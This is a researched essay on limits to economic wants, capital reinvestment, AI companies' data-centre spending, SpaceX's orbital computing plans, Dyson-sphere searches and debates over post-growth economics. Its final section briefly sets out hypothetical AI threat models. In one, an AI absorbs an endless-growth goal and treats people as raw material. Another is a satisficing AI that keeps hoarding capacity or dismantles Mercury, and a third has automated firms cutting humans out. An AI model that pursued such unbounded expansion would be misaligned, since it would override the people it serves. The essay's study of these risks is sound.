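*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, by the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022), reports a survey of 7,860 people in 33 countries on six continents. Each person imagined an absolutely ideal life and chose how much money it would take, ignoring how hard the money would be to get. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, in which the two researchers describe the work, the choices ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make someone the richest person in the world at the time.

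Fewer than a quarter of the people chose the largest sum, $100 billion. In 86 percent of the countries, most people were content with $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8 to 39 percent across countries, with no clear connection to how developed a country was. Those who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

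Ten million dollars is a limited sum, but far more than most people will ever have. Spread over 50 years, it comes to $200,000 a year. Giving eight billion people that much each year would take about 14 times current world output, or just under four doublings. Even if everyone wanted to spend $10 million every year, fewer than ten doublings would be enough. This helps reconcile the survey with the records of working hours, because people who would be satisfied after four more doublings have good reason to keep choosing goods over free time today.

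There are several reasons to doubt the answers. Nobody had to give anything up, and few people know from experience what $10 million buys, let alone $100 billion. The amounts listed may have influenced what seemed reasonable. People could also price only a life made of goods that already exist. Trammell's Mongol might have said that a hundred horses would be ideal. If future goods include much longer lives or larger minds, people may want far more than they said.

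The top answer is ambiguous too. Bain and Bongiorno treat it as a sign of unlimited wants, but someone who chose $100 billion might have been satisfied with $200 billion. Others may have wanted to be the richest person in the world, or to give the money away. These motives would affect an automated economy very differently, because someone who wants to be the richest has to keep up with rivals, but a large, finite charitable project eventually ends.

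Economists who disagreed with the survey cited papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, which used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 to argue that new wants replace satisfied ones. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed those surveys of 11,865 people and replied that the earlier papers had relied on highly selective parts of the data. Such data have one advantage over a question about an ideal life, because they cover many years in which incomes and the available goods changed. But at ordinary American growth rates, incomes less than double in sixteen years.

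### Why rich people keep saving

What people say about $10 million matters less if those who have it behave differently. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) started from the finding that households with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. If people saved only to spend later, the richest should eventually run their wealth down, or at least plan to. Carroll argued that saving for later spending and for heirs can't explain how much the richest households save. The simplest explanation he found was that they value wealth for itself, or for something it brings without being spent, such as power or status.

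However, *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) found in Norwegian tax records that rich and poor households save about the same share of their income if capital gains, the increases in the value of what they own, don't count as income or saving. If capital gains do count, the saving rate rises sharply with wealth. Suppose a shareholder has an income of $100,000, spends $90,000, and owns shares that rise in value by $100,000. The saving rate is 10 percent without the gain and 55 percent ($110,000 out of $200,000) with it, because keeping the shares counts as saving the gain.

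Rich people may therefore accumulate wealth without any strong wish to. They may keep shares to retain control of a company, to avoid tax on a sale, or because they have no use for the money. Americans in particular can reduce their tax by holding on to assets. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025), in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, estimate that the effective tax rate on capital gains is only 5 percent, because owners sell so few of the assets that have gained value.

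A capital gain can occur with or without investment in new machines. If investors become willing to pay more for an existing factory, its owner gets richer but nothing new is built. If the company keeps its profits and builds another factory, the shares may rise by the same amount, but physical output can also grow. The shareholder does nothing in either case. Managers decide whether to build, and shareholders who don't need the money seldom object.

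This habit could have a large effect in an automated economy. Consider someone with $100 million in robot factories that earn 59 percent a year, the low end of Binder's range. Spending $5 million a year would be lavish by today's standards, but it would leave $54 million in the business. The owner would be reinvesting more than 90 percent of the year's profit, even without caring about growth. To slow the expansion, owners would have to keep finding new things to spend on, or tell their companies to stop building.

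### Why a world without jobs could be different

Almost everyone in these studies either had to work or lived on wealth that other people's work helped produce. They chose mainly between goods and free time, whereas people in an automated economy would choose mainly between consuming and investing, a choice most people now make only on a small scale.

People now save for retirement, illness and unemployment, but much of that saving would lose its purpose if everyone had a secure income from capital or the government. If the income were insecure, people might save more than they do now, since they could no longer get a job if they lost it. Very high returns would be another reason to save, and neither lottery winners nor Norwegian households have been able to earn 59 percent a year.

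Work also gives people status, company and something to do. Some people might look for those things in hobbies and family life, which need few machines, and others in running ever larger businesses. Records of paid hours don't show whether people work for the money or would miss the work itself.

The most important difference may be that a survey counts each person once, while investment depends on who owns the capital. On the evidence above, most people want several times what they have now and no more, but a minority wants as much as possible, and many of the richest keep accumulating whether or not they mean to. Campbell and colleagues found that the richest 1 percent of Americans receive 45.3 percent of capital gains and the richest 10 percent receive 75.7 percent.

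If the profits of an automated economy were divided in the same way, and the richest 1 percent reinvested all of theirs while everyone else spent everything, the economy would still reinvest 45 percent of its profits. At a return of 59 percent a year, it would grow by about 27 percent a year and double in just under three years.

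## What AI and space companies do with their money now

Some of the companies building AI already invest more than their operations bring in. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion. That is about 45 percent of their combined 2025 revenue of roughly $1.6 trillion.

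The table gives the quarter's figures in billions of dollars. Most come from a Chinese financial news report, 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The figure for Amazon's capital spending is approximate because it is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
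|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 79 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |

Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, says the largest companies are spending more than their operations bring in. These four together did so by about $26 billion in the quarter, though Microsoft did not. Some of Alphabet's shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European fine and from building up an inventory of its own chips. A company can spend more than it earns for as long as others will lend to it or buy its shares, but the world as a whole cannot invest more than it produces.

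The four companies still account for only about 2.4 percent of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year. Their spending equals about an eighth of all private investment in the United States, though they spend some of that money abroad.

This spending is growing very fast, however. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that it has nearly tripled in two years, which means it has doubled about every 16 months. That is not much slower than the 9 to 14 months Binder calculated for an automated economy that consumed nothing. But Binder's machines would build more machines, while these companies are mostly bidding chips, turbines and electricians away from other uses. At this pace, their spending would absorb all the world's present investment in about seven years, so it must slow well before then unless total investment also starts to grow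 much faster.

### Who is supposed to pay

Companies are making most of this investment because they expect sales from it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and their main cloud businesses together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, about 56 percent more than a year earlier. Meta uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective, which is profitable only if the people who see the ads have money to spend.

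Many of the cloud companies' customers are AI companies. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled at the end of September. In January, when the figure was $625 billion, Microsoft said about 45 percent of it came from OpenAI.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February, has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its public share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. About half of that probably came from Anthropic, a competitor.

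Such deals can make the industry look larger than its sales to outside customers. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays a cloud company $60 of that for computing power, and the cloud company spends $40 of the $60 on chips. The three suppliers report $200 of revenue between them, but the law firm has spent only $100. If the AI company instead pays the cloud company with investors' money, there may be no outside customer yet, and the investors are betting that one will come later.

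This is still far from Korinek's economy of machines that buy for their own purposes. Anthropic rents computers so it can sell its models to people and businesses, and after the first three months either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. If those sales didn't come, the orders for computers would probably stop soon after.

Investors seem to want data-centre spending to make a profit, rather than wanting expansion for its own sake. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 percent after its results, their largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Data-centre spending wasn't the only cause, because advertising sales were also lower than investors expected. 王 reports that S&P Global, a credit-rating company, expects six large builders, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

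### SpaceX's plans for the Sun's power

A few companies have also begun to describe their plans in terms of the Sun's output. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

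Musk repeated the phrase in a memo when SpaceX bought xAI a few days later. In the same sentence, he promised AI services "for billions of people today", according to Universe Today. He also wrote about making a "sentient sun" and "self-growing bases on the Moon" that orbital data centres would pay for, Fortune (2026) reports. The June prospectus described humanity's next step as a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that would eventually reach Type II.

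The first stage would be much smaller. According to Telecompetitor, Musk plans to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, about 0.5 percent of humanity's present energy use, and later a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year. SpaceX estimates that adding 100 gigawatts a year would require putting about a million tonnes into orbit annually. By March 2026, it had launched 7,400 tonnes in total. Its new rocket, Starship, should carry 100 tonnes at a time, so this would take 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. Starship had not yet delivered a payload to orbit when SpaceX filed the prospectus.

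Musk also has a financial reason to pursue large-scale expansion into space. Wang and Saini report for Reuters that much of his pay depends on founding a permanent Mars colony and on building space data centres that use 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's present energy use. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) adds that he would receive a billion shares if SpaceX reached a value of $7.5 trillion and the colony had at least a million inhabitants.

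If SpaceX added a terawatt a year and no satellite ever wore out, it would need a century to reach 100 terawatts. Matching the Sun's whole output would take almost 42 more doublings. Rockets launched from Earth at a steady rate could never reach that output, which is presumably why Musk talks about bases that grow by themselves.

Chips are another bottleneck. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs, plan a set of chip factories called Terafab and eventually aim to make a terawatt of computing hardware every year. In June SpaceX had only a general framework with Tesla and no fixed projects. By August the two companies had announced $16.8 billion of initial spending on a plant in Grimes County, Texas, with over 100 million square feet of floor space, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX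 Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) reports that work on a second site, at Tesla's campus in Austin, began in April. The Russian news report *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) describes concrete foundations at a Texas site in late September. The initial sum is large for a chip factory but only about 2 percent of what the four big technology companies will spend this year.

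### Google's more cautious version

The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* names Google, Blue Origin and the start-up Starcloud as competitors in orbital computing. Google announced its version, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025, noting that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production. Google planned to launch only two test satellites at first, by early 2027.

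Google's researchers estimated that launching and running an orbital data centre might cost about as much as the energy for one on Earth, if launch prices fell to around $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's prospectus cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 a kilogram for the first Falcon 9 rocket. Google would therefore have little commercial reason to build in orbit unless launches became cheap enough, whatever its leaders think about Kardashev's scale.

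### How much of this exists

| Stage in early December 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Built | About 1 gigawatt of computing at SpaceX's two Colossus sites on Earth; about 9,600 Starlink communications satellites |
| Funded or under construction | Most of the four companies' $720 to $740 billion for 2026; the first Terafab foundations |
| Licensed | SpaceX's million orbital data centres |
| Planned, with no licence yet | Rival American constellations |
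| Only stated as an aim | A terawatt of new computing a year; factories on the Moon; 100 terawatts in orbit; Kardashev Type II |

On 25 November 2026, the FCC granted SpaceX a licence to launch a million satellites as orbital data centers. SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). It hopes to start in 2028. The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will launch a million satellites, because the company can keep it for seven years by launching one.

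SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deadlines altogether. The FCC sets deadlines to stop companies from holding on to radio frequencies that others want to use, but the deadlines also give a company a reason to build before it needs to. This incentive is a mild version of the race for unclaimed stars in Hanson's model.

### What the spending says about motives

The scale of SpaceX's spending fits its stated ambitions. It invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter, a third more than its revenue of $14.6 billion. Gerut reports that analysts expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

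But most of the money has gone into ordinary data centres on Earth. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion into its AI business and $1.1 billion into its space business. In its prospectus, SpaceX also justifies the investment by what customters might spend. It estimates its possible market at $28.5 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output, with AI software for businesses making up nearly 80 percent. The estimate is hard to take seriously as a forecast, but it shows what SpaceX thinks investors want to hear.

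SpaceX's prospectus is unreliable evidence of anyone's sincere beliefs. Companies use prospectuses to attract investors, which encourages grand language about the future. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that companies also have to list the risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. So SpaceX's warning that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability" doesn't prove that Musk doubts the idea, which he called a "no-brainer" in January.

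Musk's pay package is somewhat better evidence. It includes targets involving Mars and terawatts, whereas a board that cared only about profit could have rewarded him for the company's value alone. The targets probably reflect Musk's wishes more than other shareholders', because he controls the election of the board. He held 85.1 percent of the votes before the share sale, so the others could sell their shares but not outvote him.

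At least one owner with a great deal of capital therefore appears to want expansion as an end in itself. That is evidence against Imas's view that such preferences are too unusual to matter, though Musk is only one person. He also hasn't yet had to choose between expansion and profit, because as long as investors expect the data centres to make money, someone who wants to reach Type II would build much the same things as someone who wants to get rich. His actions would distinguish the two motives only if he kept building after returns collapsed. He would then need another source of money, because SpaceX now depends on lenders, shareholders and paying customers.

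### Neighbours and astronomers

People who live near proposed data centres object to the noise, the water use, the loss of farmland and the effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the following three months.

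Those sums show that residents can stop a building, but they overstate how much opposition has slowed the industry. Most of the projects in the first count were delayed rather than cancelled, and a company that loses in one county can try another. The four largest companies nearly doubled their quarterly spending over the following year. Some of the objections would disappear if the companies paid for their own power stations, so the disputes are only partly about amenities.

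Local resistance to data centres could move their expansion into orbit instead of limiting it. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes SpaceX's plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on Earth. SpaceX also presents orbit as the greener choice in its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), because it would disturb less land.

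The satellites, each 70 to 75 metres long, would instead harm the view of the night sky. SpaceX is aiming for a brightness of magnitude 7, slightly too faint to see without a telescope even from a dark place, but sensitive telescopes would still detect them. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval, which it expects to damage both research and the public's enjoyment of the sky (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Other critics worry about collisions and about the effect on the atmosphere when so many satellites burn up.

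SpaceX has promised to work with astronomers and to launch in phases so that it can measure the effects on the atmosphere, but it also argued that America's main environmental review law does not apply to activities in space. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers could not find an agency with the power to refuse a million satellites over their appearance, although a county council can refuse a data centre because residents don't want to look at it.

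## What the absence of visible Dyson spheres shows

Humanity has barely started collecting sunlight in space, but older civilisations, if any exist, may have had billions of years to do it. If technological economies usually expand until they capture their stars' energy, as Dyson thought they might, some of the results should be visible. Astronomers have searched millions of stars and more than 100,000 galaxies without confirming any cases. How much we can infer from this about economic growth depends on how many civilisations there were to find.

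The searches look for the waste heat that a Dyson sphere would give off. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), this heat would most naturally leave as mid-infrared light. If collectors at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, covered a tenth of a star like the Sun, the star would look only 10 percent dimmer in visible light, but the system would be about 60 times brighter than the star alone at a wavelength of 12 micrometres.

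### Candidates among nearby stars

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2024) looked for this pattern in about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). They calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look with Dyson spheres of various sizes and temperatures, and compared the results with measurements from three sky surveys, including mid-infrared data from the WISE space telescope.

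| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| All stars in the sample | about 5,000,000 |
| Visible to WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Outside dusty nebulae | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| Nothing wrong on inspection by eye | 7 |

In the last step, most of the stars failed because another object's light had blended with theirs. The seven that passed were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and added three weaker candidates, H, I and J.

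The most likely explanation soon turned out to be more blending of light from separate objects. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars and suggested that the infrared light came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Such galaxies can be too faint to see in visible light, and WISE's images are too blurred to separate them from a star a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

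Sharper radio images confirmed a background galaxy near candidate G (*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, 2025). Ren, Garrett and colleagues then checked the other nine candidates against older images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026). Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope settled two more cases, which Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) describe in the project's fourth paper.

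| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | Confirmed by the Webb telescope, about 1 arcsecond from each star |
| G | Confirmed by radio images, about 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| H, J | Marginal |
| F, I | None obvious |

Candidates F and I showed no obvious contamination in the older images, but neither did D and E, so F and I are not very promising. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports another unexplained source, but warm dust or a hidden background object could account for it.

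Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why Suazo and colleagues underestimated this problem in the original search. Suazo and colleagues had estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy almost directly behind them. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gave two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a background galaxy added to their light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, though other steps in the search would have removed many of them.

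The search would have missed many large economies. It covered only Dyson spheres that capture at least a tenth of their star's light, at temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin. An economy around the Sun that stopped growing after 40 of the 44 doublings would use about 6 percent of the Sun's light, which is below that threshold. The search also covered at most one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars.

### Searches of whole galaxies

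A civilisation that could surround its star could probably also reach others. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, note that humanity's most distant probes have travelled about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star. By comparison, our solar panels cover only about one part in 10¹⁷ of the area a complete Dyson sphere would need. Settlers could cross a galaxy in a small fraction of its age, even at 1 percent of the speed of light or less, so most galaxies should be either empty of such civilisations or full of them.

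Griffith's team, part of the Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies (G-HAT) project, examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared light. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be converting over half their starlight, but the team presumed these were ordinary galaxies full of dust and young stars.

A search that finds nothing limits how common visible civilisations can be. If a share f of galaxies contained them, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be about e^(−fN). This chance is 5 percent when fN is 3, so we can be 95 percent confident that f is below 3/N. For G-HAT, the limit is about 3 galaxies in 100,000, provided the survey would have detected every galaxy above the 85 percent threshold.

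Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, applied this rule to 19,617 galaxies. They concluded that at most 0.016 percent could be turning a fifth or more of the Milky Way's typical starlight into waste heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that Huang's team excluded galaxies with unusually red infrared colours, which a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have. But Huang's team had found that including those galaxies hardly changed the limit.

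Curtis and colleagues tried a more sensitive method on 129 galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, using 24 wavelength bands from ultraviolet to infrared, and found that adding Dyson spheres didn't improve the fit for any of them. When they added artificial signals to the data, they could detect Dyson spheres that captured as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies where few new stars form. In spiral galaxies, which contain more warm dust, the threshold was about 20 percent.

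None of these galaxy surveys could detect an economy that captured the output of its own star and expanded no further. Curtis and colleagues calculate that even an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to ours, would miss a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun, because its signal would be about ten times too weak. The surveys therefore test whether civilisations spread across most of a galaxy.

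### What finding nothing says about behaviour

Suppose we are equally unsure between two views of how technological economies behave. On the first, half of them eventually build something visible. On the second, only 1 in 100 does. If the expected number of civilisations within range of a search is m, and a share p of them builds something visible, then

P(no sighting) = e^(−mp)

After a search finds nothing, the odds of the first view against the second fall from 1 to e^(−0.49m). The second column of the table gives the resulting probability that expansion is common. For the last two columns, we also start with a 50 percent chance that nobody is within range, and m applies only if somebody is.

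| Expected civilisations in range (m) | Expansion is common, if m is known | Expansion is common, if the region may be empty | The region is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 38% | 45% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 35% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 42% | 84% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |

If few civilisations are within range of a search, finding no Dyson spheres hardly changes the probability that expansion is common. For example, if one star in a billion has a technological civilisation, we would expect only 0.005 such civilisations among the 5 million stars that Project Hephaistos searched.

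If we knew that ten civilisations were within range, finding no Dyson spheres would be strong evidence against common expansion. But nobody knows this, and once we allow for the possibility that the region is empty, finding none lowers the probability of common expansion only from 50 to 35 percent. This effect disappears as m, the number of civilisations in a region that isn't empty, grows. If m is a thousand, even the view that expansion is rare predicts about ten visible civilisations, so we would conclude from finding none that the region is empty, and the probability of common expansion would stay at about 50 percent.

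### Civilisations may be rare

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should not be surprised to see no signs of other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for several factors, such as how often life begins and how often it becomes intelligent. This hides how uncertain the guesses are.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. An empty galaxy would then be almost impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the product is often much smaller, and the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

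With more realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in our galaxy at 52 percent, before accounting for any searches. Including the G-HAT survey raises this to 66 percent, assuming a 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and, if they are, a 1 percent chance that any given civilisation becomes one. Most of the increase comes from a lower estimate of how often life begins. Their median estimate of how long detectable civilisations last falls by about half at most, so the lack of detections is weak evidence about what happens to economies after they become advanced.

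This conclusion depends on how little we know about the origin of life. The three researchers allow for estimates of how often life begins to be wrong by 50 powers of ten or more in either direction. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about life's early stages were less than about seven powers of ten. Finding life that began independently on Mars, for example, would rule out many of the lowest estimates.

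### Fast expanders may still be out of sight

Other civilisations may be expanding so fast that we would have little warning before they arrived. Suppose one starts to spread from 100 million light years away. If its settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, we could see them coming for 900 million years. If they travel at nine-tenths, we could see them coming for only 11 million years. Anyone looking at the sky at a random time would probably see nothing, and after the settlers arrived there might be no observers like us.

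*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model on this idea. It estimates that "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy, already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one roughly 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

The evidence for loud civilisations is indirect. If advanced life requires several very unlikely steps, its chance of appearing rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than we did, on planets of long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. If those planets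 are unsuitable for life, however, our arrival is not surprisingly early, and the main reason to believe in loud civilisations disappears.

Even in this model, expansion could be a rare choice. If we expect that our galaxy has ever had even one other quiet civilisation, then fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become loud. The loud ones would still end up with most of the universe, for much the same reason as in Hanson's earlier work on competition between colonists.

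### Saving energy for a colder universe

In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might be waiting. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin and may eventually cool to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A civilisation that mainly wanted to compute could therefore do about 10³⁰ times as much by saving its energy until then.

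Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that a computer gains nothing by waiting for space to cool. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and the original argument depended on the cold background of space being the only place to put it. But the universe still contains vast amounts of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can move its disorder there at any time. Even if the original argument's physics were right, a civilisation saving energy would have a reason to stop stars from burning their fuel, and we might notice that.

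A civilisation might also compute now but run its machines very cold. *Slysh haloes* (2026) explains that the machines' waste heat would then appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. But radiating the same power at 30 kelvin instead of 300 takes 10,000 times the surface area, so a civilisation short of building material would probably stay warm enough for infrared searches to detect.

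### Growth may end early or leave little trace

The remaining explanation is closest to Keynes's forecast. In 2009 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued that exponential growth may be unsustainable for civilisations in general, so those that pursue it collapse and the survivors grow slowly or not at all. In 2022 Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a mechanism based on cities, where activity and energy demand rise faster than population. In their account, such growth needs new inventions at ever shorter intervals to avoid a crisis, and eventually a civilisation either collapses or recognises the danger and chooses stability.

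Either outcome would have to be nearly universal to explain the absence of visible Dyson spheres on its own. If a thousand civilisations were within range and 99 percent of them stopped growing, the chance of seeing none of the others would be about 1 in 22,000. Collapse is also a weaker explanation for automated economies, because the machines could go on expanding after their makers died out.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) approaches the question by developing ten detailed scenarios for humanity's next thousand years, based on how each society would meet human needs.

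| What happens over 1,000 years | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Stability without growth | 3 |
| Collapse, then stability | 2 |
| Repeated growth and collapse | 1 |
| Continued growth | 4 |

Only one of the ten scenarios has growth fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion. In three others, Earth's atmosphere would look from a distance as it did before agriculture, even though people would still have extensive technology. A follow-up, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), notes that none of the ten combines rapid expansion with heavy energy use, and questions whether astronomers should base their searches on such growth.

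These scenarios show that people can describe, in some detail, technological futures without endless growth, but they are not forecasts, and four out of ten is not a probability. The scenarios also start from present-day Earth, so they may have little in common with societies elsewhere.

An economy could also spread widely without using much of any star's energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that automated industry might expand this way, and recommends looking for abandoned machinery on the Moon and for signals fainter than galaxy-wide waste heat. Finding such machinery would show that an alien economy had kept growing beyond its home planet, even without building a Dyson sphere.

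## Arguments for stopping, for expanding and for dividing resources

Even if every other civilisation in the galaxy had stopped growing, that wouldn't show whether stopping was a good idea. Some writers think an economy should level off once everyone has enough. Others think that leaving most of the Sun's light unused would waste an enormous number of possible lives. The solar system is so large that people who hold these opposing views might each get most of what they want.

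### The case for enough

In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, asked why people had not stopped chasing wealth as Keynes expected. They thought rich societies had forgotten to ask what wealth is for. They answered with seven basic goods: health, security, respect, personality (roughly, the freedom to shape one's own life), harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. None of these needs an economy that keeps doubling, and working long hours to earn more can crowd out friendship and leisure. Critics can object that governments should not decide what a good life is, but a government that aims for growth has made a similar decision.

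In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) applies this kind of thinking to a world where machines do most of the work. Ruan would judge an economy by how well it turns abundance into good lives, and would not let extra output make up for a severe shortfall in something essential, such as health.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) add a safety argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that if companies develop advanced AI in an economy that aims for endless growth, the AI will learn to pursue growth too, and might come to treat people as raw material.

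They would rather have AI practise "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any aim to an extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram whose inner ring shows what people need and whose outer ring shows how much pressure the planet can take. The outer ring matters for safety because an AI with only minimum standards to meet could keep adding spare capacity, like the one told to make at least a million paperclips. But the Doughnut's limits apply only to the Earth, so an AI could respect all of them and still take Mercury apart.

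O'Neill and colleagues also offer no experiment showing that an AI picks up its goals from the surrounding economy. The argument is plausible, though, when AI systems get their goals more directly, from companies that tell them to maximise profit.

The general case against growth rests partly on the disputed claim that extra income does little for people whose needs are met. In 2023 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported that most Americans' happiness keeps rising with income, and that each doubling of income adds about as much happiness as the one before.

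Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines AI that does exactly what markets reward. A company can invest whatever it has left after its costs:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Suppose two automated companies each produce 100 a year, lose 20 to wear and tear and pay 20 in tax. One pays its owners 30 and keeps 30. The other pays its owners nothing and keeps 60, so it has twice as much to invest. Pueyo expects competition to eliminate payments to people. Companies would then buy only from one another, and their spending "would serve no purpose". Pueyo compares people who still collected profits to parasites and considers them unlikely to survive the competition.

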